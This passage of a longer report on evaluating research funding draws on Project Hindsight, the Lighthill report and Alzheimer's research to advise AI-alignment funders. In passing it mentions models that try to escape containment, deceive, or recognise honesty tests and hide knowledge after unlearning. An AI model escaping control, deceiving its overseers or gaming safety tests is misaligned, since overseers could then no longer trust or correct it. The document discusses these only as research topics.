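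One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress slowed. This is partly convincing, since there would be less urgency and fewer dangerous systems to study. But slower progress would also give long-term agendas such as agent foundations time to produce results, so they might become better investments just as their funding disappeared. A donor can reduce this risk by selling some AI shares early and setting aside enough money to pay the grants it has already promised.

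### An experiment on alignment grants

Neither the Alignment Project's guidance nor Open Philanthropy's 2025 call mentions assigning reviewers or grants at random. Manifund's Trace database would not be enough to study how funders choose projects, because it records grants but not rejected applications.

A fund with 800 short applications could run an experiment on its reviewers at little cost. It could recruit specialists in several agendas, general safety researchers and scientists from outside the field, then randomly assign three reviewers to each application. That would produce 2,400 reviews, slightly more than Boudreau and colleagues had. The fund would quickly learn how much its reviewers disagree and whether specialists judge applications in their own agendas more harshly.

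The organisers could also test the novelty penalty more directly by preparing, with the applicants' permission, two versions of some proposals with the same plan and budget. One version would emphasise the project's links to established work, and the other how it departs from that work. If reviewers scored the second version lower, the quality of the idea could not explain the difference. Asking reviewers to estimate the probability of success and the value of success separately would show which estimate the emphasis on novelty affects.

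Testing whether the chosen projects do better is much harder. The fund could put 120 good applications in a lottery and give grants to 60. Three years later, experts who didn't know which teams had won could judge what each team had produced. With 60 teams in each group, the fund could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need almost 400 teams in each group, so several funders would have to pool their lotteries. Some teams that lost would also find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less effective than they were.

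An alignment fund should therefore start with the experiment on reviewers and keep its rejected applications and every score. If it later holds a lottery, even a small one, it can pool the results with those of other funders.

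## Looking back at what funded research achieved

To find out what past grants achieved, evaluators can trace a success back to the research behind it, or take a list of grants and follow each one forward. Science policy researchers have done both since at least the 1960s, and their conclusions have often depended on how many years their studies covered.

### How far back to look

The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research had produced better weapons. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked and traced it back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

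Most of these events came from people working on an already defined problem. Basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, but some undirected research, which scientists did only to extend knowledge, took 20 years or more. An early version of the findings stated that recent undirected science had contributed very little. The department rewrote that passage after agencies that supported basic research raised concerns.

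The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. Some of the histories go back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events in these histories were research with no particular use in mind, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

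The two studies disagree largely because the Hindsight teams counted only work done after the Second World War. In the TRACES histories, about 70% of the undirected events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Leaving out those older events would have cut the share of undirected research from 70% to about half, or somewhat less. Half is still far more than "very little", so the time window can't be the only reason. The Hindsight teams studied improvements to existing weapons, while the TRACES researchers chose new inventions, which probably depend more on recent science. The researchers also classified events differently, and each sponsor got a result that supported its own budget.

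The Hindsight report acknowledges these limits. It says that someone who knew no wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor, and suggests that undirected research is useful largely because it educates the engineers who later do applied work. Tracing a weapon back to its components will miss this benefit.

The report also found that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from outside the recognised experts of the time, a less famous finding that matters for a field with one dominant funder. In a sample of these cases, the researcher's peers often knew about the approach but disagreed about its merit, so the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. The report concludes that every area of science needs several sources of funding. The sample includes only people whose ideas worked, so it can't show how many others left their peers and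 failed.

Both studies have this weakness, because research that led nowhere never appears in the history of a success. Tracing also takes a lot of expert labour. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* describes this as a barrier for science agencies and examines citation links as an alternative. In alignment, such links would miss the same work that any bibliometric map misses.

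### When a few projects pay for the rest

Congress later asked whether two decades of federal energy research had been worth the money. The answer came in the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), which covers the Department of Energy's work on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. The two programmes had cost about $22 billion. A committee examined 39 cases and divided the benefits into economic, environmental and security benefits. It also divided them by how certain they were, which depended on whether the technology was finished and whether anyone had reason to use it:

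| | Technology finished | Technology unfinished or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions favour its use | Realised benefit | Knowledge |
| Conditions might come to favour it | Option | Knowledge |
| Conditions will not favour it | Knowledge | Knowledge |

Better refrigerators, for example, had already saved people money. A cleaner way of generating electricity from coal counted as an option because it was technically ready but the market did not yet favour it. A failed attempt to build a Stirling engine for cars had produced only knowledge.

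The grid would suit alignment because much of the research is a kind of insurance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has produced realised benefits, since companies use it in their products. A reliable method for containing a model that tries to escape would be classed as an option until a model tried to escape, and an evaluator who counted only realised benefits would give the method no value before then.

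The committee estimated that the efficiency projects it reviewed had brought net economic benefits of about $30 billion, while the whole efficiency programme had cost about $7 billion. Most of the benefits came from three fairly modest projects on buildings. Fossil fuel research from 1986 to 2000 brought $7.4 billion in benefits at a cost of $4.5 billion, but the work from 1978 to 1986 had brought only $3.4 billion at a cost of $6 billion. Much of the early money had gone into large demonstration plants for turning coal into other fuels.

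The committee chose its 17 efficiency cases by judgement, and they account for only about a fifth of that programme's spending. The overall result still holds, because $30 billion exceeds the cost of the whole programme even if every other project was worthless. Assigning credit is a bigger problem, because companies and other agencies contributed to most of the projects and the committee found no reliable way to calculate the department's share. But even a quarter of the $30 billion would cover the programme's cost.

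When returns are this uneven, the typical project is a poor guide to the portfolio. Suppose a funder pays for 20 projects at $1 million each. Three return $20 million each and the other 17 return $500,000 each. The portfolio returns $68.5 million on $20 million, although the typical project loses half its money. The evaluator should spend most of the time on the three winners, because the portfolio's result depends on them. If two of them would have happened without the funder, the portfolio still makes a profit, returning $28.5 million. If all three would have happened anyway, it loses more than half its money.

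The National Research Council concluded from its cases that a research programme in which no project fails is too conservative. This is right, but it also gives a bad funder an excuse. A funder whose grants have all failed can always say that big successes are rare, and that may be true. If 3% of good alignment grants lead to something very valuable, a fund that makes 60 of them has a 16% chance of no such success.

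Random samples have the same difficulty. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* reports on Project Retrosight, which followed a stratified random sample of 29 research projects from three countries. This avoids the selection problem in Hindsight and TRACES. Far fewer of the projects had broader economic effects than had informed health policy or product development. But if only 3% of projects are big winners, a sample of 29 has a 41% chance of containing none. A funder with many grants should therefore follow a random sample forward to learn how often its grants achieve anything, and also trace the field's main successes back to see whether it paid for any of them.

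### Grading grants two years later

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, followed small grants forward. The fund supported work meant to improve the long-term future, including AI safety, and Sempere looked at two rounds of grants that were at least two years old. The method was a quick search of Google and two forums for each grantee, followed by a judgement of how the project had gone compared with expectations. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and graded the other 23:

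| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six projects with unknown outcomes had also done so, the figure would be 74%. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%, which is lower than the grades imply. Sempere found this rate disappointing at first, but then thought it might be about right for a fund that bets on rare big successes.

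The main weakness is the unknown projects, which received 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but followed up on some of the grants and learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for outsiders to recognise. A quick search therefore favours work that outsiders can easily find and recognise, as an inventory does. This may partly explain why people with experience of the kind of work they proposed did much better, since they are more likely to have a website and an audience.

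The grades also measure how a project did relative to expectations, not how much value it produced. A small project that beats modest expectations gets a higher grade than an ambitious one that falls short, even if the ambitious one achieved more. Sempere sometimes found the grantmakers' reasoning opaque, so it wasn't always clear what they had expected.

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee but showed the full set only to some of the fund's members, because a public verdict could harm people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if it was wrong. The public version includes two examples, neither of them a research project. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that the real test is whether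 the videos lead to more researchers, donors or wider social change. The other grant, of $50,000, kept a community centre in Moscow running, and its assessment relied largely on the organiser's own account.

Keeping the details private was considerate, but it prevents outsiders from checking the grades or learning which kinds of research did well. A fund could publish the results by research agenda without naming anyone, although this would do little to protect people in an agenda with only eight researchers. It could also let grantees read and respond to their assessments before publication.

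The average grant matters less to a donor than what an extra donation would pay for. An evaluator might be able to measure this using the grant round described in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). After applications had been open for about a month, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and accepted applications for two more weeks. If the fund's records show which grants it could make only because of the donation, an evaluator could compare them with the rest.

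### The reappraisal of mechanistic interpretability

An evaluation can also cover a whole research agenda. Mechanistic interpretability is a good case because it grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, and some of its leaders have since lowered their hopes. Researchers originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely enough to check them for deception.

Google DeepMind's team moved away from this aim in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team now chooses safety problems that suit its skills and tests its progress with experiments. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explained the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were studying a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, and found that steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's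 internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research took a harsher view in 2026, that mechanistic interpretability had been a net loss because of the people it absorbed. This can be true even of research that produced useful results, if those people would otherwise have done something better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 interpretability researchers produced 40 units of safety and would have produced 60 on another safety agenda. If all of them would have joined that agenda, the field lost 20 units. If half would have taken ordinary jobs in machine learning instead, the alternative was worth only 30 units and the field gained 10. The field breaks even if two thirds would have joined the other agenda. Interpretability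 plausibly drew in many people who liked the science and had little prior interest in safety, but nobody seems to know how many. A survey of the researchers could give a rough idea.

One defence is that the researchers gained skills they can now use on other safety problems, as Google DeepMind's team is doing. But the best argument is that the pessimism came too early. By late 2026 there was new evidence about an old obstacle. Many neurons (the basic units of a network) seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron, for example, reacted to pictures of both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before studying them.

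Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. In the image model that had convinced many people, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this mainly to flaws in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that stands to benefit from positive results.

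In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in modified models. Finally, they helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, apparently only hide it. This last result is probably the best argument for looking inside models, because a developer who relied on ordinary tests might have released a model that still had the knowledge.

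This evidence supports the agenda's aim more than the methods researchers used to pursue it. If Cammarata is right, many teams spent years on tools for a problem they had mostly misdiagnosed. That would be a correlated failure, since all these teams relied on the same explanation of why neurons looked confusing. A funder could have reduced this risk cheaply by paying a few people to keep studying neurons directly.

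Some researchers never gave up the original ambition. *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations for what networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment, which it calls an ambitious bet that tackles the core difficulties directly. The pragmatic version has its own flaw, according to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*. Its projects have to beat simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so they survive by scoring well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. That is a real drawback, but a team that never compares its methods with simpler ones can go years without noticing that the simpler ones work better.

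It is too early to say whether the agenda was worth its cost. Someone who ended the assessment in December 2025 would have recorded a retreat and missed a year of contrary results.

### Ambition and abandoned agendas

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun wishes that the typical AI safety researcher chose much more ambitious problems and argues that job and funding incentives discourage this. Braun wanted to celebrate people who had made ambitious attempts anyway. But if Shlegeris is right about interpretability, an ambitious agenda can do harm by attracting too many people. The two views are compatible, because a field can have too few ambitious agendas and too many people working on one of them.

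Braun also sees high value in narrow projects, especially for new researchers, and mainly wants people to be aware that they are choosing them. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 forum post, is more critical, comparing most of the field to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It claims that researchers choose easy problems over those that could decide whether humanity survives, but offers little argument for this. People who think today's models are a good guide to later ones would call the same work realistic.

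Braun's claim about incentives is easier to support. Reviewers at the American medical school penalised very novel proposals, and the Howard Hughes investigators, whose funder tolerated early failure, produced more hits as well as more flops. Retrospective evaluation could make the problem worse. If a fund gives new grants mainly to people whose last project succeeded, applicants will propose safe projects. But praising every ambitious attempt would reward vague plans. A fund could instead ask whether the team tested its main idea properly, stopped when the evidence turned against it, and published what it learned.

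This would be easier if the field kept better track of failed agendas. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 Shallow Review moved agendas known to be inactive to a "Graveyard" and separately listed active ones without public output. For most of these, the people involved were asked whether the review had missed any work. This separation helps because a team that publishes nothing may still be doing well. But inactivity doesn't show why an agenda ended. Its idea may have been wrong, its funder may have lost interest, or its researchers may have carried the idea into another agenda. A short interview with each former team would probably be the easiest way to find out, and would keep new teams from unknowingly repeating a failed attempt.

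### Credit, timing and measures of success

A grant achieves only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the second can never be observed. The Hindsight investigators hoped to calculate a return on research spending but had to give up, partly because a new weapon combined a hundred or more advances that were worth little separately. Alignment research has the same difficulty. If a company catches a deceptive model through an interpretability tool, a behavioural test and an employee's suspicions, there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

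*What just happened?* warns that people can easily invent reasons why their own work made the difference, because the past could have gone in so many ways. It describes this problem as worst inside AI companies. An evaluator should ask people with no stake in the project, and check whether other teams were close to the same result. If another team was about to publish the same method, the grant only made it available a few months sooner. Where funders award grants by lottery, comparing applicants who won with those who lost gives a better answer.

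Choosing when to judge results is harder in alignment than in energy. If useful ideas take nine years to be put to use, as those from directed research did in Hindsight, nearly all the alignment grants of the 2020s are too recent to judge. Software should reach users faster than missile parts, and a company can try a new method on its next model, but theoretical work may still take much longer. A funder could review its grants after two, five and ten years, and treat the first review as provisional. But someone who expects very capable AI within two years has to make the important decisions before the later reviews.

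Most evaluations measure something that is easier to measure than safety. Evaluations of research grants usually count papers and citations, and the obvious measure for fellowships is jobs. By that measure, a fellowship whose graduates all find work at AI companies looks like a complete success, even if half of them build products and would have been hired anyway. The Hindsight teams at least required that somebody had used the research in a weapon. The equivalent in alignment would be a developer adopting a method, delaying a release because of a test, or dropping a safeguard after researchers showed that it didn't work. But use doesn't guarantee safety, since a company can adopt a monitor that misses the most dangerous behaviour.

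Grantmakers can make later evaluations much easier by recording their expectations when they approve a grant. For example, they could write down the probability that a developer will use the result within three years, and what event would count as failure. If they give 50 unrelated grants a 20% chance each, about 10 should succeed, and 5 to 15 successes would be consistent with good judgement. Two successes would suggest that they were too optimistic, and 25 would suggest that they could take more risk.

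## Cases where research assessment misled

Researchers and universities respond to how funders judge them, so an assessment can change the research it was meant to measure. It can also make a funder too confident in a poor decision. Both have happened in other fields, although people usually dispute how much of the damage the assessment caused.

### Australia pays for papers

In the 1990s, Australia used a formula to allocate part of universities' research money. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and publication counts entered the formula in 1995, alongside research income and student numbers. The government wanted to reward quality, but every refereed article earned the same amount, regardless of the journal. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculates that a publication was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307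 in 2002.

Butler sorted the journals in a large citation index into four groups by citations per paper, then followed Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group:

| Journals by citations per paper | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
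| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Output rose most in the least-cited journals. The pattern appeared in almost every field, but not in hospitals or government laboratories, which the formula didn't cover. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. This is fairly good evidence that the formula made universities publish more.

The claim that research got worse is more doubtful. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 developed countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and concluded instead that both output and quality had improved. They argued that any effect the funding had on quality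 was positive.

The dates support part of their objection, since Australia had already dropped to tenth place two years before publications entered the formula. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, summarises Butler's reply that universities knew about the policy and began to respond before it formally started. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a decline either before or after the policy started would support the theory.

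Butler also emphasised citations per paper, while the critics emphasised total citations. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quarter of the journals, and papers in the four quarters average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. If its output then grows at the rates in the table's last column, its total citations rise by 33%, but its citations per paper fall by 11%. This difference explains only part of the disagreement, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average had risen too. Butler also replied that a paper in a little-cited journal isn't necessarily a poor one.

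*When social scientists disagree* (Martin, 2017) tried to explain the disagreement. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023), Martin thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker found both effects in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions with more papers per researcher tended to have more citations per paper, but a smaller share of their papers in the top quarter of journals. A correlation across regions can't show what caused the Australian trend. *Science of science* (2022) notes that a causal claim must also explain how a national policy changed individual researchers' behaviour and how that produced the national trend.

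Alarms about national decline can also come from the way analysts count papers. Leydesdorff (2017), in *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, attributes an earlier scare about British science to two choices analysts made. They gave each country only a fraction of an internationally co-authored paper, so Britain lost credit as its researchers collaborated more with colleagues abroad. They also used a fixed set of journals, which missed new areas of research.

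Publication counts proved hard to remove from Australia's funding formula. In 1999 the government proposed to drop them because they seemed to have encouraged volume at the expense of quality. But more than half of the universities received an above-average share of their formula money through publications, and for one the share was over 40%. The universities' joint committee objected, and the government gave way. It then nearly trebled the money it distributed by formula, and kept publication counts until 2017.

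### When a measure becomes a target

The Australian case is a standard example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A long publication list is a reasonable sign of productive research until someone pays for papers. Researchers can then also lengthen the list by splitting results or choosing easier questions, which makes it less informative.

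Suppose a researcher has ten months. A solid paper takes five months and will get 20 citations, while a thin one takes two months and will get 3. The researcher could write two solid papers and get 40 citations, or five thin ones and get 15, but a funder who pays per paper would pay two and a half times as much for the five thin papers.

Norway tried to avoid this when it began paying for publications in the 2000s. Schneider explains in *Publications or Citations* that the system's designers knew about Australia and divided journals and publishers into two levels. Publications in the upper level earn more points. That level covers the leading outlets, which produce about a fifth of the world's publications in each field. In the invented example, awarding three points for a solid paper and one for a thin one would be enough for solid work to earn more, by six points to five.

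Norway's output then rose considerably, but its citation impact improved only a little. *Science of science* reports that a later comparison found no shift towards weaker journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) disputes this modest success, arguing that the evidence does not show the Norwegian model doing better than the Australian one.

Indonesia's guidelines of 2012, 2014 and 2017 for promoting academics encouraged publications in international databases but treated conference papers and journal articles alike. Purnell found that the share of conference papers then rose far above the global norm, which didn't happen anywhere else in South-East Asia. Conference papers are often quicker and easier to publish, and the timing suggests that academics chose them for that reason, although Purnell didn't ask them. Newer guidelines give journal articles slightly more weight.

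Performance-based funding may have little lasting benefit to offset these distortions. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019) cites Checchi et al. (2019), who found that it increases output for a few years and has no average effect on quality. But *The effects of performance-based research funding systems* calls such effects among the most contested issues in science policy.

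Alignment funders mostly read proposals instead of paying per paper, which makes the Australian mistake less likely. But AI tools make it more tempting to produce thin papers wherever someone counts papers. If these tools cut the time needed for a thin paper to one month and for a solid paper to four, ten months of thin papers would earn 10 points under the Norwegian-style rule and ten months of solid papers would earn 7.5, so the rule's weights would no longer protect quality. Safety tests may be even more tempting to game. If a funder rewards teams for raising a model's score on a test of honesty, the teams may train the model to recognise the test.

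### Journal rankings and work between disciplines

A measure can also steer research towards certain subjects. British business schools use a list of journals, ranked by the Association of Business Schools, to decide where to publish and whom to hire or promote. Leading academics at the schools compile the list from expert opinion, citation statistics and editorial judgement. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) tested whether the list disadvantages some kinds of research by comparing three leading business schools with three centres for innovation studies, a field that draws on economics, sociology, engineering and other subjects to study how new technology arises.

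One of their measures of interdisciplinarity is

D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the share of a centre's references that go to discipline i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between disciplines i and j, estimated from citations. For example, suppose one centre divides its references equally between cell biology and biochemistry, with a distance of 0.2, and another divides them equally between geology and psychology, with a distance of 0.9. Counting each pair in both directions, the first centre scores 0.10 and the second 0.45. A simple count of disciplines would have put them level.

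The innovation centres were consistently more interdisciplinary than the business schools. The highest-ranked journals covered a narrower range of disciplines than the lower-ranked ones, so the business schools came out ahead when judged by journal rank. Rafols and colleagues found that citations did not support that lead. They gave less weight to a citation from a paper with a long reference list, because researchers in some fields cite much more than those in others.

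This bias matters because British universities receive funding based on a national assessment. Other researchers had found that journal rank was by far the strongest predictor of a department's result in 2008, even though the assessment didn't formally use rankings. Rafols and colleagues concluded that the bias could cost innovation centres substantial funding, though they didn't measure the loss. They also cite research suggesting that British economics departments had responded to assessment by favouring mainstream economists when hiring. Baccini cites an argument that journal lists have made business research less relevant to the wider world.

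The evidence is limited because the sample was only six organisations, and four of the five researchers worked at one of the innovation centres, so they had an interest in the result. Earlier studies of peer review had mixed results. One found that proposals to the US National Science Foundation got slightly worse grades if they were more interdisciplinary, while another found no such bias among 185 Dutch physics programmes. In a survey about the 1996 British research assessment, 51% of researchers thought it inhibited interdisciplinary work and 24% thought it promoted such work, but the survey's organisers found no evidence of systematic discrimination.

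Alignment has no official list of journals, but many employers treat papers at the main machine learning conferences as a sign of ability. Research on AI agents that uses economics or law fits those conferences less well, and agent foundations work often appears only on a forum. A fund that used conference papers as a quick filter could reject good applicants in the areas that seem to have too few people. Funders could mostly prevent this by reading the work itself, since the field is still small enough.

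### The Lighthill report

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, then the main funder of university science, had to decide how much AI research to support. It asked James Lighthill, a famous specialist in fluid dynamics, to review the field. McCarthy points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had no previous acquaintance with AI and cited many researchers but no specific papers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill describes the report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. It was meant to help other lay people prepare to study specialist reports.

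Lighthill thought that factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). He was much more dismissive of research on AI for its own sake, most of which he saw as an attempt to build robots. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible five-step plans and 100 billion billion possible twenty-step plans. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones.

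The council published the report with replies from specialists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that Lighthill had left no place for AI as a science of problem-solving in general, separate from automation and the study of the brain. British support for AI nevertheless shrank to a few universities, and the government did not invest heavily again until the Alvey programme of 1983.

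Histories of AI often blame the report for this decline. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had guided Lighthill before he began, so the review was less independent than it seemed. Agar also traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. If the council already wanted to limit its spending, the report may have served mainly to justify doing so. Lighthill also can't have caused the whole slowdown, since American funding fell in the 1970s too, partly because Congress had told the Department of Defense to support only research with a clear military purpose.

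Lighthill's criticism of the methods of 1973 has held up quite well, since researchers had promised more than those methods could deliver, but his broader pessimism has not. AI systems now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems, and the same system can do all three. But they rely on large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of data and computing power, not on the programs he reviewed. More money for those programs in 1973 might have kept skilled people in Britain without bringing today's systems much closer.

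A similar review could easily go wrong in alignment. After two months of reading, a reviewer who values practical results would probably praise monitoring, as Lighthill praised automation, and dismiss agent foundations. The damage would be greatest if the main philanthropic funder relied on that opinion, though researchers whose agenda that funder rejected could still apply to a dozen others. Funders can reduce the risk by using an outsider's review to prepare for specialist advice, as Lighthill proposed, and by not telling the reviewer what conclusion they expect.

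### Alzheimer's disease and the amyloid hypothesis

A whole field can also judge its research by one theory. Since the early 1990s, the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease has been the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of the protein amyloid beta in the brain triggers the disease. Genetic evidence supports it, because some rare mutations that affect amyloid production cause Alzheimer's in middle age.

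Critics say other ideas were judged by whether they fit the amyloid theory. In 2019, the health news site STAT published an investigation by Sharon Begley in which researchers with rival theories described years of rejected papers and grant applications, which they blamed on reviewers and funders who believed in amyloid. This testimony is worrying, but it can't show how much good research the field lost, since some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak. Nobody seems to have compared reviewers' scores for amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality. Reviewers' general dislike of very novel proposals could also explain some of the rejections.

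Several drugs that targeted amyloid failed in large trials during the 2010s, which seemed to support the critics. Two later antibodies did better. Their trials used a dementia scale that runs from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse:

| | Lecanemab (2022) | Donanemab (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
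| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling or fluid on scans, with the drug | 12.6% | 24.0% |

If decline is steady, people on lecanemab were about as ill after 18 months as people on placebo had been after 13. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly say that removing amyloid slows the disease, which would be surprising if amyloid played no part in it. Critics can reply that a half-point difference on an 18-point scale is smaller than many doctors would notice in a patient, and that the drugs carry serious risks. Supporters expect the benefit to grow with longer or earlier treatment, but these trials were too short to show whether it does.

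The trials do not show whether the theory crowded out other research. A theory can be partly right and still receive too much of the money, just as it was a mistake to put all ten teams on the better agenda in the earlier example. Judging whether that happened here would require knowing what the alternatives would have achieved with more support.

The field also targeted something easy to measure. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved another antibody, aducanumab, because it removed amyloid from the brain, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients. Its maker abandoned it in 2024. When a method visibly changes something inside a model, alignment researchers are similarly tempted to assume that the model's behaviour will become safer.

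### Whether classifying the portfolio changed it

Alzheimer's funders had a tool that could have shown such concentration. In the early 2010s, the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, created the International Alzheimer's Disease Research Portfolio (IADRP), a database where funders in several countries list their grants. Its taxonomy, the Common Alzheimer's Disease Research Ontology (CADRO), sorts each project into a broad category, such as diagnosis or care, then into a topic and a narrower theme.

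Broad research categories can hide how much a field depends on one theory. Amyloid and many of its biological rivals all fall under the molecular causes of Alzheimer's disease. A funder who looked only at broad categories could see that care received little money compared with biology, but not that one theory dominated the biological research. An alignment database with a single category for interpretability would likewise hide how many teams rely on the same explanation of how networks store concepts.

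Research on Alzheimer's became more varied after the database appeared, and drugs in trials now target inflammation and many other processes, but this is weak evidence that classification helped. Congress increased the NIH's annual funding for research on Alzheimer's and related dementias from less than $500 million in 2011 to more than $3 billion in 2021, so the agency could add new topics without cutting old ones. The failed trials also gave researchers and funders a reason to try other approaches.

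Funders joined the database at different times, so a better test would compare changes in each funder's spread of topics after it joined with changes among funders that hadn't joined yet. Funders already planning to diversify might have joined early, so an analyst would also need to check their trends before they joined. Alignment funders could make such a test possible by recording their grants under a common taxonomy now, before they start to coordinate.

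Alignment research is in some ways more vulnerable than Alzheimer's research to being misled by a popular theory, because its funding is more concentrated and a small group of people review one another's ideas. But alignment researchers can test many ideas on existing models in weeks, whereas an Alzheimer's trial needs well over a thousand patients and a year and a half. They should therefore find out sooner that a popular theory is wrong, as long as somebody funds the experiments that could refute it.

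### Genes that remain unstudied

People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists have long known that most papers concern a small minority of them. In 2018, Stoeger and colleagues investigated why in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. They collected hundreds of features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its product cells make, and trained a model to predict how many papers had been written about it. A handful of features predicted this well. Most of these had made a gene easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s, and they mattered more than the gene's importance to health.

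New methods have since made many of the other genes accessible, but researchers have been slow to turn to them. A researcher who picks a well-known gene can buy ready-made materials, cite a large literature and expect reviewers to understand the project. Stoeger and colleagues also found that junior scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to go on to lead a laboratory.

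This concentration is partly defensible. Building on existing knowledge is often efficient, and some genes are well known because they are important. But a neglected gene may look unimportant only because nobody has studied it, and these reasons cannot explain why genes that were convenient to study in the 1980s still get more attention decades later.

Maps of the neglected genes have been available for years, but the neglect continues. In a later study, Richardson, Stoeger and colleagues found that experiments covering the whole genome turn up little-studied genes, but researchers tend to leave them out when choosing which results to highlight. Researchers know about these genes but have reasons to prefer familiar ones. The NIH took a more promising approach in 2014 with a programme that paid for data and laboratory tools for little-studied proteins, which reduces the cost of working on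 them.

Alignment researchers have similar reasons to study what is convenient. Many interpretability methods were first tested on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that anyone can download, and a fellow with three months will usually choose a problem that already has software and a benchmark. But software costs almost nothing to copy, and AI tools make it cheaper to write. If a funder wants more people to study collusion between agents, paying for a good public test environment may help more than publishing another map showing how few people work on the problem.

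### Reforms and their effects

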